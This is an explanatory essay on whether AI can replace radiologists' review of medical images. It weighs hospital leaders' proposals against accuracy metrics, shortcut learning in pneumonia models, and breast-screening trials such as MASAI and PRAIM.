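# Can AI Replace Human Review in Medical Imaging and Other High-Stakes Decisions?

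## The argument for removing the human check

Radiologists are physicians who interpret X-rays, mammograms, CT scans and other medical images. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do part of that work, and hospitals mostly use it as an aid. The software marks or scores an image, and a radiologist decides what goes into the report. Some hospital leaders, companies and researchers argue that this human check should end once the software makes fewer errors than the people it would replace. People make similar arguments in other fields, for example about algorithms that estimate a defendant's risk in bail and sentencing decisions.

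Mitchell Katz, an internist by training, runs NYC Health + Hospitals, the largest public hospital system in the United States. On 25 March 2026, he told a panel held by Crain's New York Business that "we could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment" if hospitals were ready to take on the regulators. According to Radiology Business' *CEO of America's largest public hospital system says he's ready to replace*, AI would read each scan first, and radiologists would see only those it flagged as abnormal. Katz expected large savings and wider access to breast cancer screening, and asked the other hospital heads on the panel whether they had any reason not to press New York State to change its rules. Sandra Scott, who runs a small Brooklyn hospital on tight margins, agreed. David Lubarsky, head of the Westchester Medical Center Health Network, said the AI already in use there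 is "actually better than human beings". He added that for women not at high risk, a negative result is wrong about 3 times in 10,000.

Mohammed Suhail, a radiologist in San Diego, replied that AI-only readings "would immediately result in patient harm and death" and that the administrators were "easily duped by AI companies". Suhail offered no error rates to compare with Lubarsky's. Suhail's stronger argument is that hospitals will gladly cut costs at patients' expense as long as the law lets them. If that is right, a hospital that stands to save money is a poor judge of whether its patients still need the check. Doctors Council (2026), the union of Katz's physicians, also objected, though it welcomed technology that strengthens doctors' judgment.

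Jack Brunner, who directs radiology for Los Angeles County's health department, questioned the savings. According to AuntMinnie's *ARRS*, a report from the April meeting of the American Roentgen Ray Society, he said radiology labour accounts for less than 1% of the department's $9.2 billion budget. That is less than $92 million a year, while the department expects its deficit to reach $1.2 billion within four years. Replacing every radiologist would not close that deficit, but it would still save a good deal of money. Brunner's figure is also not relevant to the access to screening that Katz hoped for.

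### Hinton's forecast

The idea is at least a decade old. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) recounts that Hinton thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most. The economist Joshua Gans, who attended, recalls that the other AI pioneers on stage did not object.

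Since the forecast, the number of radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10%, and their average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. American residency programmes offered a record 1,208 places in diagnostic radiology that year, according to Mousa in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*. The Mayo Clinic's radiology staff grew by 55% after the forecast, to more than 400. In November 2026, O'Donnell and Jones found in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* that radiologists were still in demand and that hospitals were struggling to staff the imaging teams around them.

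In an email to Lohr (2025), reported in *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon*, Hinton admitted to speaking too broadly. Hinton said the forecast was only about image analysis and was wrong about timing but not direction. The radiologist John Mongan is less forgiving, saying in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Premature Autopsy* that the forecasters "understood computer vision but didn't really understand radiology".

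None of this settles whether AI reads images better, and Gans is right to separate Hinton's prediction from the advice to stop training people. Radiologists could stay in work even if software read every scan more accurately than they do. Medicare and Medicaid, the main American public insurers, pay for an imaging study only if a licensed physician performs the final read. Reading is also a smaller part of the job than outsiders suppose. Mousa cites a 2012 study of three hospitals in which staff radiologists spent 36% of their time on it. Demand also keeps rising, with caseloads up 25% between 2018 and early 2025.

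Accuracy has to be judged by comparing programs and radiologists on the same images, and some of these comparisons favour Hinton. In September 2026 Alibaba's research academy and a Chinese university hospital published a model for abdominal CT scans whose average accuracy was higher than that of 23 of the 26 radiologists in the comparison, according to Sina's *诺奖得主Hinton预言十年后 阿里通用医疗影像AI登Science正刊* (2026). Hinton seems to have been right about the direction, at least for that kind of scan. But he now expects "a combination of A.I. and a radiologist" to do most image interpretation within a few years, and to do it more accurately. If so, a program could become more accurate than the average radiologist without making radiologists redundant.

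### The four premises

Katz's proposal and Hinton's original forecast both lean on a line of reasoning that is easier to judge when written out. Call it the argument from accuracy:

1. The AI makes fewer or less harmful errors than the people it would replace.
2. A human check of its output does not cut errors enough to be worth its cost.
3. Failures that the check would have caught can be caught in other ways.
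4. Error rates and cost are all that matter.

Therefore human review should go.

The argument is strong where radiologists are scarce. Jeff Chang, a former emergency radiologist, read 150 to 200 studies per night shift for a decade. A person working at that rate will miss things, and time spent confirming that normal scans are normal is taken from patients who have something wrong. So the check harms some patients as well as costing money. Chang later co-founded a company that sells AI to radiologists, but he thinks the idea of replacing them never made sense.

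The argument needs all four premises. People usually dispute the first, and without it a hospital would be buying cheaper but worse readings. But the first premise does not imply the second. Suppose that a program misses 12 cancers in a group of women and a radiologist reading the same scans misses 15. If only 4 women are on both lists, a clinic that recalls every woman flagged by either reader will miss 4 cancers instead of the program's 12, but it will also raise more false alarms. If all 12 of the program's misses are among the radiologist's 15, the radiologist finds no cancers that the program missed. The two error rates are the same in both cases. Premise 2 therefore depends on how much the errors overlap, and on whether the radiologist still looks as hard after seeing the program's answer.

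Premise 3 is about unexpected failures. A tired radiologist misreads some scans on one night, but a hidden defect in a program, as Mousa points out, could harm thousands of patients before anyone notices, because every hospital that runs the program has the same defect. A physician who opens each scan might notice that something is wrong, so a hospital that removes that physician needs another way to detect such problems.

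Someone can accept the first three premises and still reject the conclusion by rejecting premise 4. A patient may want little from a scan beyond a correct result, though even in medicine it is unclear who is responsible for a diagnosis that software missed. But a defendant whom a judge keeps in jail may also want reasons, and a person who is responsible for them, no matter how accurate the algorithm is.

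### From image to score to error rate

An imaging AI is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. To train one, developers collect images for which they already have an answer, called a label, such as a biopsy result or the agreed opinion of two or three experts. The program takes the brightness of each pixel and outputs a number, for example between 0 and 1, for how likely the image is to show the disease. A training procedure compares that number with the label, adjusts the internal values slightly to shrink the gap, and repeats this across the whole collection. CheXNet, a pneumonia detector from 2017, learned from more than 100,000 chest X-rays. Most products still look for one finding in one type of image, but the new abdominal model described in *RADAR* covers 146 findings. It learned from more than 400,000 CT examinations and the reports physicians had written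 about them, with no hand labelling.

The program produces a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold, or operating point, at which a score counts as positive. A lower threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. In one breast screening study, discussed on the podcast Behind the Knife, mammograms were scored from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read each mammogram that scored 10, and one radiologist read each of the others. The score usually comes without an explanation, which Smithsonian Magazine notes makes it harder for a radiologist to decide when to overrule the program. This weakens the human check and lends some support to premise 2.

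If 60 of the 10,000 women at a routine breast screening have cancer, the prevalence, or the share of the group with the condition, is 0.6%. In this example, the program has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning it flags 80% of the women with cancer, and a specificity of 98.5%, meaning it clears 98.5% of the women without it.

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 48 | 149 | 197 |
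| Cleared | 12 | 9,791 | 9,803 |
| Total | 60 | 9,940 | 10,000 |

The program finds 48 cancers and misses 12. It also raises about 149 false alarms, since 1.5% of 9,940 healthy women is a larger number than 80% of 60 sick ones. A woman with a flagged scan will want to know her own chance of having cancer, which is the positive predictive value:

48 ÷ (48 + 149) ≈ 24%

So about one flag in four is correct. The negative predictive value is the share of cleared women who do not have cancer. Here it is 9,791 of 9,803, or 99.88%, which means about 12 in 10,000 negative results are wrong.

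Lubarsky's "3 times out of 10,000" is a figure of this last kind, and it depends heavily on how many women in the group have cancer. If 60 of 10,000 women have cancer, a program needs a sensitivity of about 95% to reach that figure. If only 15 do, the program in the table reaches it with its 80% sensitivity, because it misses 3 of the 15. Clearing every woman in that second group without looking at any scans would be wrong only 15 times in 10,000. Lubarsky's figure may well be accurate, but readers can't tell from it whether the program is excellent or ordinary unless they also know the prevalence.

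Lubarsky later complained of being misrepresented. Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI* reports that he meant the claim to cover only low-risk patients with "an essentially negative scan", which AI reads correctly 99.97% of the time, as well as a radiologist does. This is the same error rate of 3 in 10,000, applied to a narrower group. Taken literally, the narrower claim is even less informative, because accuracy on scans that are in fact negative doesn't measure how many cancers a program misses.

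### Where the human stands

A human is in the loop when a person decides or approves each case. A human on the loop supervises the system as it runs and can step in, for instance by pulling out odd cases or switching the program off if it suddenly starts flagging twice as many scans. A human is out of the loop when nobody is involved in the case. The US Food and Drug Administration makes a similar distinction. It requires a licensed physician to read the scan and sign the chart when a tool is assistive, but not when the tool is autonomous. Regulators have now certified a few autonomous tools for narrow uses. Katz's plan would keep a radiologist in the loop for flagged scans and have no human involved in cleared ones.

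"Human review" also covers several different jobs. The most thorough is a full second reading, in which a person examines the whole image and reaches an independent judgment. At Johns Hopkins Medicine, a radiologist and an AI program interpret each mammogram separately. If the program flags something, the radiologist looks again, and a second radiologist gives an opinion if doubt remains. The doctors always make the final decision. European programmes usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, which is known as double reading. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial of 700,000 women at 30 British sites in which software replaces the second reader and the first reader is still human.

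Records can look much the same whether a physician wrote a report or signed off on a machine's draft, since a physician's name is on every report. A physician who signs off on a draft starts from the machine's answer. Chang's company, for example, sells software that writes the conclusions section of a radiology report. Whether the sign-off amounts to a check depends on how often the physician goes back to the image before signing.

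Katz proposed that radiologists review only the flagged cases. In the example above, they would open 197 scans instead of 10,000, which is where the savings come from, and they could spare many of the 149 healthy women a biopsy. The 12 missed cancers would be among the 9,803 scans the radiologists never saw, so only a more sensitive program could catch them.

Audits and appeals happen after a result has taken effect, so they are more a way of meeting premise 3 than a check on the individual case. In an audit, staff re-read a sample of past cases. A random sample of 1,000 cleared scans from the example would contain about one missed cancer. A sample of that size could reveal a gross breakdown, but it is far too small to show that misses had risen from 12 to 18. An appeal depends on the affected person spotting the error. That can work for a claimant whose welfare payments have stopped, because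 the claimant at least knows that something has happened. But a woman whose cancer the program missed is told that her scan was clear, so she has no reason to contest the result until she has symptoms.

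## What it means to read images better than a doctor

A program said to read images better than doctors may have beaten only their average. Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) reported in *CheXNet* that their program detected pneumonia on chest X-rays "at a level exceeding practicing radiologists". They compared it with four Stanford radiologists on 420 X-rays using F1, a measure that combines the share of pneumonia cases a reader finds with the share of the reader's pneumonia diagnoses that are correct. The program scored 0.435 and the radiologists averaged 0.387. Individually, the radiologists scored 0.356, 0.365, 0.383 and 0.442, so the best of them did at least as well as the program.

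Rajpurkar and colleagues graded CheXNet against each radiologist's labels, and graded each radiologist against the other three and CheXNet. No laboratory test established which patients had pneumonia, so the scores measure agreement more than correctness. A radiologist who spotted a pneumonia that the other radiologists and CheXNet missed would have received a lower score for it.

A claim that an AI is "more accurate" than a doctor is incomplete unless it specifies the task, the comparator (whom the AI has to beat), the reference standard (what counts as the right answer) and the operating point. CheXNet's task was to label a single frontal image, without a side view or the patient's history. The CheXNet paper acknowledges that up to 15% of accurate diagnoses need the side view and that radiologists do worse without the history. A hospital physician has a different task, which is to diagnose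 pneumonia from the X-ray together with symptoms such as fever and cough.

Even for mammograms, there is more than one way to define the task. *The evaluation of artificial intelligence in mammography-based breast cancer screening* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2025) compared a commercial program with 1,258 trained readers on 1,200 British mammograms, scoring them both on whether they flagged the correct breast and on whether they marked the exact site of the cancer. A program that flags the correct breast because of a harmless shadow gets full credit on the first measure, although a biopsy of that shadow would miss the tumour.

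### ROC curves and AUC

Suppose that a program scores seven mammograms. The three women with cancer get 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the four without it get 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Three possible thresholds would give these results:

| Threshold | Women with cancer flagged | Healthy women flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 1 of 3 | 0 of 4 |
| 0.60 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.35 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 4 |

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs for every possible threshold. The horizontal axis is the share of healthy women flagged, and the vertical axis is the share of cancers flagged. The curve starts at the bottom left, where the program flags nobody, and ends at the top right, where it flags everybody. A good program's curve rises steeply at first, because the program gives its highest scores to women who have cancer.

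The area under this curve, or AUC, is also the chance that a randomly chosen woman with cancer scores higher than a randomly chosen woman without it. There are 3 × 4 = 12 such pairs here. The woman with cancer who scored 0.9 outscores all four healthy women, the one who scored 0.7 outscores three, and the one who scored 0.4 outscores two. That makes 9 of 12 pairs, so the AUC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

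AUC is convenient because nobody has to choose a threshold first, but a clinic does have to choose one. Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues (2026), in *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, reviewed 26 studies and warn that AUC averages over thresholds that no screening programme would ever use. Two readers can have the same AUC and make very different mistakes. If a reader answers only yes or no, the curve is two straight lines meeting at one point, and the area under it is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Reader A below has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, and reader B has 75% and 95%. Both have an AUC of 0.85. Among 10,000 women, 60 of whom have cancer, they would do this:

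| | AUC | Missed cancers | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A | 0.85 | 6 | 1,988 |
| Reader B | 0.85 | 15 | 497 |

Reader A finds 9 more cancers and raises 1,491 more false alarms, or about 166 for each extra cancer. Which reader is better depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

### When a flag is worth it

That comparison also determines where the threshold should be. Let *p* be the probability that a patient has the disease, C_FP the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. The costs include harm to the patient, such as an unnecessary biopsy or a cancer that doctors treat too late. Flagging the scan is a mistake only if the patient is healthy, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. Clearing the scan is a mistake only if the patient is ill, so its expected cost is *p* × C_FN. Flagging is the better choice when

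*p* × C_FN > (1 − *p*) × C_FP

which rearranges to

*p* > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss is 9 times as bad as a false alarm, a clinic should flag every scan with more than a 10% chance of disease. If a miss is 50 times as bad, the threshold drops to 1 in 51, or about 2%. Reader B is still better than reader A at that ratio, because each extra cancer reader A finds comes with 166 false alarms. If a miss is 200 times as bad, reader A is better.

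The formula needs a true probability, and a program's score of 0.02 may not mean a 2% chance of disease. The formula also doesn't specify how much harm each kind of error does, and countries seem to disagree about that. *Use of artificial intelligence for image analysis in breast cancer screening programmes* (Freeman, Geppert and colleagues, 2021) puts the false positive rate in screening at about 2% in Denmark, 3% in Britain and 11% in the United States. A Danish and an American radiologist could be equally skilled and still raise very different numbers of false alarms, so comparing them without accounting for how cautious each one is could make one wrongly appear more skilled.

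Researchers can avoid the problem by setting the AI's threshold to match the radiologists' specificity and then comparing sensitivity. Ciurescu and colleagues could compare thresholds for nine studies. Three matched specificity in this way, and four used a threshold that came with the program. The other two chose the threshold that performed best on the test data, which inflates the result.

### Better than whom?

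Comparing a model with radiologists' average performance is reasonable for a hospital that plans to replace its whole radiology staff, but less reassuring for patients whose scans now go to the best reader. CheXNet beat the average but not the best radiologist, and Alibaba's abdominal CT model beat 23 of 26 radiologists.

Two radiologists working together are harder to beat. A Swedish study that Freeman and colleagues reviewed ran three commercial programs on the mammograms of 8,805 women and compared them with the radiologists' original decisions. The best program did as follows:

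| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI program | 81.9% | 96.6% |
| First radiologist | 77.4% | 96.6% |
| Second radiologist | 80.1% | 97.2% |
| Both radiologists, after discussion | 85.0% | 98.5% |

The program found more cancers than either radiologist alone, though its small lead over the second radiologist could be due to chance. The two radiologists together found more cancers than the program and raised fewer false alarms. Each radiologist catches some of the other's misses, and discussing disagreements removes some false alarms. The other two programs found about 67% of the cancers, fewer than either radiologist.

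AI did worse in a larger Swedish comparison. When set to match the first radiologist's sensitivity, the program that won an international competition had a specificity of 88%, compared with the radiologist's 96.7%. That difference means 1,200 false alarms per 10,000 healthy women instead of 330. Across the three studies that used radiologists' original decisions, Freeman and colleagues found that 34 of 36 programs were less accurate than a single radiologist, and none was as accurate as two or more together. These programs are now at least five years old, so the counts are a poor guide to current products, but they show that a program that beats one radiologist may still do worse than two radiologists reading each scan.

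At night, an emergency physician or a junior doctor often acts on an X-ray hours before a radiologist reads it. A program less accurate than a radiologist might still help these doctors. CheXNet's test doesn't show whether it would, because the test compared the program with four radiologists who had between 4 and 28 years of experience, and because a general doctor who has examined the patient also has information that the program lacks.

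Some patients have no one to read their scans. Rajpurkar and colleagues cite a World Health Organization estimate that two thirds of the world's population lack access to diagnostic radiology. The screening program in the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98.5%, found 48 cancers and raised 149 false alarms. Compared with no screening, using it is worthwhile if a missed cancer is more than about three times as bad as a false alarm (149 ÷ 48), provided that someone can do the biopsies and treat the cancers. In the Swedish clinics above, the same program would find fewer cancers than the two radiologists and raise as many false alarms.

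A high AUC doesn't show that an AI outperforms radiologists either. In a Korean cohort that Ciurescu and colleagues reviewed, the AI had an AUC of 0.80 and the radiologists 0.74. In another cohort, the AI had a higher AUC of 0.83, but the radiologists had 0.93.

### What counts as the right answer

A biopsy settles whether a suspicious spot is cancer. Clinics don't biopsy women whose mammograms look normal, so researchers have to wait and see who develops cancer. Waugh, Evans and colleagues (2023), in *Performance of artificial intelligence in 7533 consecutive prevalent screening mammograms*, counted interval cancers and also those that turned up at the next Australian screening round two years later. In seven of the 12 studies in Freeman and colleagues' review, follow-up lasted less than two years, which can hide misses and make a reader look better. (Courts are worse off, since nobody can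 observe whether a jailed defendant would have reoffended if released.)

Testing AI on old records can also underrate it. In two studies of AI as a first filter, from Germany and Sweden, nobody followed up the women whom the radiologists had cleared. The studies therefore counted no missed cancers against the radiologists, and the AI could at best tie with them. Where researchers did follow women up, the AI might flag a cancer that the radiologist had missed. The woman would get no biopsy, and if the cancer surfaced only after the study ended, the correct flag would count as a false alarm.

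Chest X-ray studies often rely on weaker answers. Software extracted CheXNet's training labels from other radiologists' reports, so the program learned to predict what a radiologist would write, mistakes included. Researchers use such labels because few imaging datasets come with expert labels that others can reuse, a shortage Peng (2025) describes in *The Evolution of Radiology Image Annotation*.

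### Why test results can look too good

Cancer is rare in screening, so researchers often add extra cancer cases to a test set, a practice called enrichment. This makes a program's flags look more reliable than they will be in a clinic. In the example with 60 cancers among 10,000 women, about 24% of the program's flags were correct. In a test set where 22% of the women have cancer, about 94% of its flags would be correct, with the same sensitivity and specificity.

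Enrichment need not change the AUC, which measures how well sick women are distinguished from healthy ones, regardless of how many there are of each. Ciurescu and colleagues found nearly identical average AUCs for AI in enriched sets (0.891) and in ordinary screening groups (0.889). The radiologists' scores are more doubtful. In laboratory tests, radiologists often lack the history and earlier scans they would normally consult, and they know that no patient depends on their answer. Freeman and colleagues found five small laboratory studies, with 1,086 women in total. In all five, AI used alone or as an aid outperformed a single unaided radiologist. The larger studies, which used decisions from real clinics, mostly had the opposite result.

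A program can also reach the right answer by a shortcut, a feature that goes along with the disease in the test data but isn't a sign of it. For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues rebuilt CheXNet's design and trained it on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from those two places but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

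At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. Ranking images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861, because most of the positive images came from Mount Sinai and most of the negative ones from the NIH. A network could recognise either hospital's images more than 99.9% of the time. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. Within each hospital, where recognising the source doesn't help, the pneumonia program's AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

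Zech and colleagues then tested this explanation by varying how common pneumonia was at each hospital in the training data. When 5% of patients at each hospital had it, the AUC was 0.739 on new X-rays from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When 9.9% had it at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new X-rays from the two hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are rough, since only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the experiment is strong evidence that the program was using the hospital an X-ray came from as a clue.

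Other shortcuts could still work at a new hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so a program may learn to look for the tube. It would then do well on patients already in treatment but could miss the untreated ones who most need a diagnosis.

According to *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis*, most published COVID-19 detectors used non-COVID images from children aged one to five, so a program could score well by telling children from adults. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* describes an attempt to remove such clues by avoiding the age mismatch and cropping the images to the lungs, but the programs could still recognise where an image came from.

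The remedy is external validation, or testing a program on patients from hospitals that supplied none of its training data. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, the models' predictive performance fell by half on such a test. A single external test isn't enough, because hospitals differ from one another. Ciurescu and colleagues pooled 14 mammography studies covering 1.2 million examinations and found an average AUC of 0.890. But they estimate that the AUC in a new screening programme could plausibly be anywhere from 0.731 to 0.960, so they want each programme to run its own test before using AI.

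### From the Google study to clinical trials

*International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (2020), by Scott McKinney and colleagues at Google, describes a mammography program "capable of surpassing human experts in breast cancer prediction." The program's false positive rate was lower than that of the original readings by 5.7 percentage points in the American data and 1.2 in the British data. On the American mammograms, the program had a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 84%, compared with 48% and 81% for the radiologists.

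The program did better on both measures, so the American result holds however one weighs missed cancers against false alarms. But Freeman and colleagues noted that these radiologists, each reading alone, were less accurate than one would expect in ordinary practice, and that the reason was unclear. The American study counted any cancer that appeared within 27 months, and some of those may not have been visible on the original scan. That would lower the program's sensitivity as well as the radiologists', so it can't explain the gap between them.

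Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*, complained instead that Google had not released its code and had left out settings needed to rebuild the program. They called Google's paper a "promotion of a closed technology". McKinney's team then published the missing settings and said researchers could apply for access to the British images. They would not release the program itself, citing patients' privacy and the danger of people using an unregulated medical device. Those are serious reasons, but the refusal meant that outsiders could not test the program on their own patients, a test that CheXNet's design had failed.

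Prospective studies, in which the AI reads the scans of women currently being screened and its flags can lead to a biopsy, have partly replaced retrospective comparisons like these. Some, like the Swedish MASAI trial, randomly assign women to AI-supported or standard reading. Radiology AI research has become much more rigorous, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Charles Kahn on AI Advances in Radiology Publishing* (2026), but only four of the 26 studies that Ciurescu and colleagues reviewed were prospective or randomised.

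Many trials test whether AI is non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than a set margin. This is often the relevant test, because a hospital that wants to save radiologists' time may not need the AI to be better. Researchers choose the margin in advance, such as finding 10% fewer cancers than standard reading. They then calculate a confidence interval, the range of results compatible with the data. If even the worst end of that range is within the margin, they conclude that the AI is non-inferior.

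Finding no significant difference between a program and doctors does not show that the program reads images better. In the Swedish comparison of 8,805 women, the best program found 605 cancers and the two radiologists together found 628, a gap that could be due to chance. In a smaller study, the gap would have been even easier to attribute to chance, though the program would have been no better.

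In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish trial, AI and two radiologists read the same women's mammograms. Ciurescu and colleagues report that AI with one radiologist found 1.04 times as many cancers as the two radiologists, with a confidence interval from 1.00 to 1.09. AI alone found 0.98 times as many, with an interval from 0.93 to 1.04, which also met the trial's standard for non-inferiority. AI alone might therefore find anywhere from 7% fewer cancers than two radiologists to 4% more. That range is non-inferior if the margin is 10%, but not if it is 5%. Choosing a margin means deciding how many extra missed cancers are acceptable to save radiologists' time.

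## How specialised imaging systems compare with radiologists

The best evidence for premise 1, that AI makes fewer errors than the people it would replace, comes from breast screening. Researchers there have completed a randomised trial and followed the women for two years to see who developed cancer. Studies of AI for X-rays and CT scans have mostly tested programs on stored images.

### The MASAI trial

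Between April 2021 and December 2022, Swedish researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each examination. In the other group, a program first gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist then read the low-risk examinations and two read the high-risk ones, with the program marking suspicious areas for them. The final results in the table come from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026). The detection rates come from an earlier analysis of the trial, which *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews.

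| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists in the AI group also did 44% less reading, which implies that nearly nine in ten examinations went to a single radiologist.

The trial's main outcome was interval cancers, with 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group, a ratio of 0.88. Allegretto's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* reported that AI-supported screening "reduces interval cancer diagnosis by 12%", and *AI support in breast cancer screening*, the announcement from the trial team's own Lund University, also led with the 12%. That figure is correct for the women in the trial, but the trial doesn't establish that AI caused the difference. The 95%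 confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. If the two methods were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 41% of the time. A European expert panel correctly described the reduction as nonsignificant in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

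The trial does show that screening with AI was non-inferior on interval cancers. The margin allowed up to 20% more, and the confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more, just inside that limit. This range equals about 6 fewer to 3 more interval cancers per 10,000 women. A health service that wants to save radiologists' time may find it acceptable, particularly since the most likely value is fewer interval cancers with AI.

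The gain in sensitivity has stronger statistical support (p = 0.031), but it is easy to misread. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which is about 80.5% for the AI group (6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55)). The AI group had 1.4 more cancers found at screening per 1,000 women but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have surfaced within two years.

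Some of the extra cancers would have turned up at the next screening or later, when they might have been harder to treat. Others might never have caused symptoms, so the women were treated unnecessarily, a harm known as overdiagnosis. Sánchez points out that the trial's endpoints included neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer. Other findings are more encouraging. According to Lund University, most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. Sensitivity for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue and are the most likely to be harmless, was no higher with AI (90.7%) than without it (91.8%). The AI group also had fewer large interval cancers (38 against 48) and fewer of the more aggressive types (43 against 59), although Gommers and colleagues present these counts only as descriptive.

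The next screening round should help to settle whether AI mostly found dangerous cancers early. If it did, fewer should be found in the AI group in that round. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Allegretto that the team plans to check for this.

A radiologist read every examination in MASAI. The trial is therefore good evidence that one radiologist with AI can do the work of two, but it never compared AI alone with a radiologist. A cancer that the program scored low but the radiologist found still counted as a success for the AI group. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, also noted in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) that the trial was limited to one country, one program, one type of mammography machine and radiologists with moderate to high experience.

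### PRAIM, where radiologists chose when to use AI

The German study PRAIM was more than four times as large and covered a wider variety of clinics. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, analysed the examinations of 461,818 women at 12 sites, involving 119 radiologists and machines from five manufacturers. Two radiologists read each examination, with or without software from the Berlin company Vara. The software tagged 57% of examinations as normal. If a radiologist using the software judged one of the most suspicious 1.5% to be clear, a "safety net" warning appeared and showed where to look again.

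After statistical adjustment, pairs of radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one of the pair used the software and 5.7 when neither did, a difference of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Pairs using the software also recalled slightly fewer women for further tests.

The adjustment is the weak point. Nobody assigned women to AI at random. Radiologists chose case by case whether to use the software, and they could see its "normal" tags in their worklist before choosing. Some read the tagged examinations with it and then went back to their usual viewer for the rest, partly because that viewer had better tools for difficult cases. This left the comparison group with more than its share of cancers. Eisemann and colleagues had not expected this and had to change their analysis plan. They gave the most weight to examinations that were about equally likely to be read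 with or without AI, given who was reading and how the software had tagged them. The correction made a large difference:

| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The correction changed the result from AI being associated with slightly more detected cancers and many more recalls to it being associated with many more cancers and no increase in recalls. The corrected figures are probably closer to the truth, because the bias was real and several other methods supported the result. In a placebo analysis, where AI should have made no difference, the method found a difference of only 0.8%. But no correction can account for unrecorded reasons for switching viewers, such as a radiologist noticing something odd at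 a glance. Vara staff also co-wrote the study.

Ciurescu and colleagues note that non-randomised studies of AI in screening report larger and more precise gains than the prospective trials do when pooled, as one would expect if confounding inflated the gains. The MASAI trial is an exception, since its 29% increase in detection was larger than that in PRAIM, a non-randomised study. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* reports that AI-assisted reading in Denmark also found more cancers, about 1 more per 1,000 women, while recalls fell by a fifth. AI probably helps radiologists find more cancers, though the size of the effect is uncertain.

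PRAIM provides weaker evidence than MASAI that the extra cancers were worth finding. About 0.6 of the 1.0 extra cancers per 1,000 were in situ. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance, and Eisemann and colleagues did not yet have interval cancer results.

PRAIM offers limited evidence of how much the errors of software and radiologists overlap. The safety net led to 204 cancer diagnoses in women whom a radiologist had first judged to be clear. Radiologists in the AI group found 20 cancers in examinations that the software had tagged as normal. This suggests that the software caught more cancers missed by radiologists than the reverse. But the 20 may undercount the cancers the software missed, because radiologists typically spent only 16 seconds on an examination tagged as normal.

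### Google's program in British screening

A direct test of premise 1 must compare the program's own decisions with people's. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, reports that programs only matched the decisions radiologists had made in ordinary screening. A newer version of Google's 2020 program has since done better.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of an AI program on the mammograms of 115,973 women from five British screening services. The study used a strict standard, counting every cancer that appeared within 39 months, including those found at the next screening. The program flagged 54.1% of the women with cancer, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader. Its specificity was slightly lower, at 94.3% against 95.2%.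 For invasive cancers, the program was also more sensitive than the two readers' final decision after arbitration (54% against 46%).

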